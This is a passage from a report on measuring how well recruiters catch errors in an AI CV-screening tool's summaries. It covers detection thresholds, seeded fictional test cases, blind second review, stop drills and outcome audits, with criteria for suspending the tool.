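A positive value means that recruiters lean towards approval. With the same sensitivity, recruiters who queried 30% of sound summaries would catch 84% of the errors, while those who queried only 2% would catch 30% of the errors. A poor hit rate can therefore have two causes. If recruiters' threshold for querying is too high, the employer can stop rewarding speed and tell them to query more. If their sensitivity is low, they need better evidence on the screen, more time or more training.

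*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best threshold. If correct decisions bring no extra benefit, it reduces to

β* = (share of sound cases ÷ share of errors) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

A recruiter should query a summary when the signs she sees are at least β* times as likely in a wrong summary as in a sound one. In the larger employer's example, 7% of the flagged summaries contain a harmful error. If a false alarm costs €10 and a miss costs the employer €200, β* is (0.93 ÷ 0.07) × (10 ÷ 200), or about 0.66. The recruiters in the test were working at a threshold of about 2.2, so they required evidence more than three times as strong as they should have. At the best threshold, they would catch about 85% of the errors and query 31% of the sound summaries. Counting the applicant's losses as well would lower the threshold further.

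A recruiter who catches ten errors out of ten has an infinite *d*′. Analysts avoid this by adding half a case to the hits and one to the total, which gives a hit rate of 10.5 ÷ 11. The formula also assumes that evidence varies equally among wrong and sound cases. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, finds that this assumption fails for airport X-rays and recommends an adjusted measure. Nobody seems to have checked the assumption for CVs, so the employer should report the hit and false-alarm rates alongside *d*′.

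Decision thresholds can also shift without anyone noticing. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people were about equally accurate with different designs of AI support, but those who received recommendations, including experts, needed less evidence before deciding.

### Seeding errors without harming anyone

The employer should never put an error into a real applicant's summary, because a recruiter who missed it would harm that person. Fictional applicants avoid this, provided that they cannot take anyone's place on a shortlist:

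1. Write fictional CVs that resemble real ones. Put an error into a third of the summaries and leave the rest sound.
2. Give each fictional applicant a marker that the recruitment software can read but recruiters can't see.
3. Set the software to leave marked applicants out of rankings, messages and statistics. Try this first on a copy of the system, as if recruiters had missed every error.
4. When a recruiter finishes a marked file, tell her that it was a test and whether she was right.
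5. Before any shortlist or rejection goes out, check that every fictional applicant has been removed. If one is missing, hold everything until someone finds it.

In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) similarly added 100 old mammograms to a working breast-screening service, under fictitious names and patient numbers, and blocked them from official reports. The 14 radiologists had agreed in writing to take part, and none reported recognising an inserted case. Recruiters should likewise know that the employer seeds errors, but not when.

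The seeded errors should match those the tool makes, including omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and tested AI reviewers on them. The best system caught 71, and the seven errors every system missed were all omissions. Litvak did not measure false alarms and does not know how closely the planted errors resemble real ones, so the results don't establish how sensitive the systems are or how they would perform on ordinary papers.

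People may miss omissions and other errors about equally often. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and co-authors in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of each type. It would therefore not be surprising if an employer's reviewers caught well below 60% of errors.

One hundred seeded errors shared among ten recruiters are enough to assess the team but too few to judge individuals. The practice sessions after an update have the same limit. Buser found that airports need about 100 seeded events per screener for a reasonably reliable individual score.

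### Why seeding can overstate vigilance

Airports have long used seeded errors to test their baggage screeners. Software adds stored images of guns, knives and bombs to about 1% to 4% of the X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of these images.

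Some of the images were recognisably fake. Screeners rated 34% as containing a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags. A seeded CV could be just as easy to spot if its layout were unusually tidy or its employer did not exist.

Tests with real objects can produce much worse results. Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help* reports that US airport security failed to stop 95% of the dangerous items in a 2015 internal government test. That test covered different airports and probably involved more than reading X-ray images, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Buser compared seeded scores with covert tests at one European airport and concluded that the scores can be a valid measure of real detection.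 Even so, the scores can rank screeners correctly while overstating how well all of them detect real threats.

Seeding also makes errors more common, and people find common things more easily. In a study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers inserted into their ordinary work, where about 1% of cases had cancer. When six of them later read the same cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. They could tell that the second session was an experiment, which could explain some of the difference, though one might expect doctors to try harder when they think the patients are real.

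The effect is stronger for very rare targets. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches in a phone game about airport screening and found that detection fell steeply as items became rarer. This is partly because people need stronger evidence before reporting a rare target, but *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* notes that they also look at fewer objects when targets are rare.

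Adding many more test cases does not necessarily make people better at telling errors from sound cases. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, had volunteers search for simulated tumours and raised the share of images containing one from 4% to 44%. Hits and false alarms both rose, but the volunteers' ability to tell images with a tumour from those without stayed about the same.

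The recruitment tool's flagged summaries are fairly well suited to testing with seeded errors. Adding 25 seeded errors and 50 sound test files to 2,000 summaries a month would raise the share with errors only from 7% to about 8%, and the employer would have its 100 seeded errors after four months. Fewer than 1% of unflagged summaries contain an error, so the same 25 seeds in a sample of 200 would make errors more than ten times as common. For unflagged summaries, the employer should rely more on other methods.

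### Blind second review

A second recruiter who doesn't know the first one's verdicts can check a random sample of the original summaries for real errors, including summaries the first recruiter approved. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), second readers could see the first reading. When that reading was wrong, their odds of still reaching the right decision were about twice as high if it came from AI as if it came from a radiologist. The difference came mainly from dismissing the AI's false alarms, so it is weaker evidence about missed cancers, but it suggests that people challenge a colleague less readily than a machine.

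Two blind readings also make it possible to estimate how many errors both recruiters missed. If each recruiter finds 30 errors and 18 of them are the same, the estimated total is 30 × 30 ÷ 18, or 50. Together they found 42, so about eight remain. This calculation assumes that the recruiters miss errors independently, but Chen and Howe cite earlier research in which a second searcher tended to miss what the first had missed. If that raised the overlap from 18 to 24, the estimate would fall to about 38 even though the true total was still 50.

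The employer should act on a query from either reader instead of taking a majority vote. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that pooling several people's judgments usually reduced misses, but not in a condition where targets were rare and individuals missed more than half of them. If three recruiters each catch 40% of errors independently, a majority vote would catch 35%.

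### Timed stop drills

An auditor can confirm that the system has a stop button without anyone pressing it. In a drill, the employer sets up a test vacancy with fictional applicants, raises a false alarm without warning and times the response.

Suppose an employer runs a test in which the alarm sounds at 4 pm and rejections are due to go out at 8 pm. The person in charge is on leave, but her deputy sees the message at 4.50, and the scores are hidden by 5.10. The rejections still go out because a separate program sends them, and nobody had connected it to the stop control. They reach only a test mailbox, and the employer has found a fault that no checklist would reveal.

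The drill should continue until staff have a list of the affected applicants and have started reading CVs by hand. The ICO suggests agreeing how long the fallback should be used while developers repair the system. If that is two weeks, managers should have to name the people who would do the work for that long, not just for the afternoon of the drill.

### Outcome audits

Some errors become apparent only later. Breast-screening programmes re-examine earlier mammograms when a woman develops cancer after a clear result, and *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* notes that European guidelines recommend regular reviews. *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis* found that radiologists in a Dutch region with about 900,000 screening examinations had missed roughly a quarter of the cancers that appeared between screenings.

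An employer rarely learns that it rejected a suitable applicant, so it has to look for such cases. An analyst could take 300 random rejections a quarter, read each CV in full, and decide whether the applicant should have reached the shortlist. At five minutes each, this takes 25 hours. Finding four wrongly rejected applicants would suggest about 120 among 9,000 rejections a month, although the true number could plausibly be between 50 and 300. The analyst could find the payroll applicant this way even if no rule had flagged the applicant's summary and no recruiter had opened her CV.

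Hindsight can distort these audits. Evans and colleagues note that estimates of missed cancers range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the reviewer knows that cancer appeared later. The analyst should therefore read rejected and shortlisted applications mixed together, without seeing scores or outcomes. Complaints are useful leads, as are rejected applicants whom another department later hired, but the employer should count both separately from the random sample.

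### When to retest and when to suspend the tool

Langer and colleagues do not specify how often to test. Monthly seeding gives a regularly updated figure, but some changes call for a new test immediately.

| Change | What to test |
|---|---|
| Model update | Seeded errors of the kinds the new version makes, before full release |
| New use, language or type of document | A new set of seeded and sound cases from that use, before it starts |
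| New recruiter | Practice cases before she reviews alone |
| Several recruiters leave, or caseloads rise sharply | The team's hit and false-alarm rates |
| New person in charge of stopping the tool, or new software connected to it | A stop drill |

Small declines will be hard to detect. With 100 seeded errors in each test, a fall from 60 errors caught to 50 could easily be due to chance, but a fall to 45 probably isn't.

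Before seeing any results, the employer should decide which ones would lead it to suspend the tool. It had set a limit of 150 harmful errors a month, the number that recruiters would make without the tool. By the earlier formula for remaining errors, recruiters must catch at least 38% of the errors in flagged summaries to stay within that limit. The employer should therefore suspend the automatic ranking if recruiters catch fewer than 38 of the 100 seeded errors. If they catch between 38 and 47, the lower end of the 95% interval is still below 38%, so the employer should hold rejections, add a second reader and seed another 100 errors.

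The 60 hits in the example are enough to pass, but that score may overstate how many real errors recruiters catch. As a rough check, if real detection were lower by the same proportion as in the mammography study, where it fell from 88% to 70%, recruiters would catch about 48% of real errors and miss about 136 a month, which is still within the limit. But if the blind reviews or the outcome audit show that the number missed is clearly above 150, the employer should suspend the ranking regardless of the seeded score.

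A failed stop drill should also suspend automatic rejections until the employer has fixed the fault and passed another drill. Under EU rules, many airports require security screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening. An employer can do the same with individual recruiters once it has enough seeded cases for each. If the whole team's hit rate has fallen, the employer should first check the caseload, the review screen and the latest model update.
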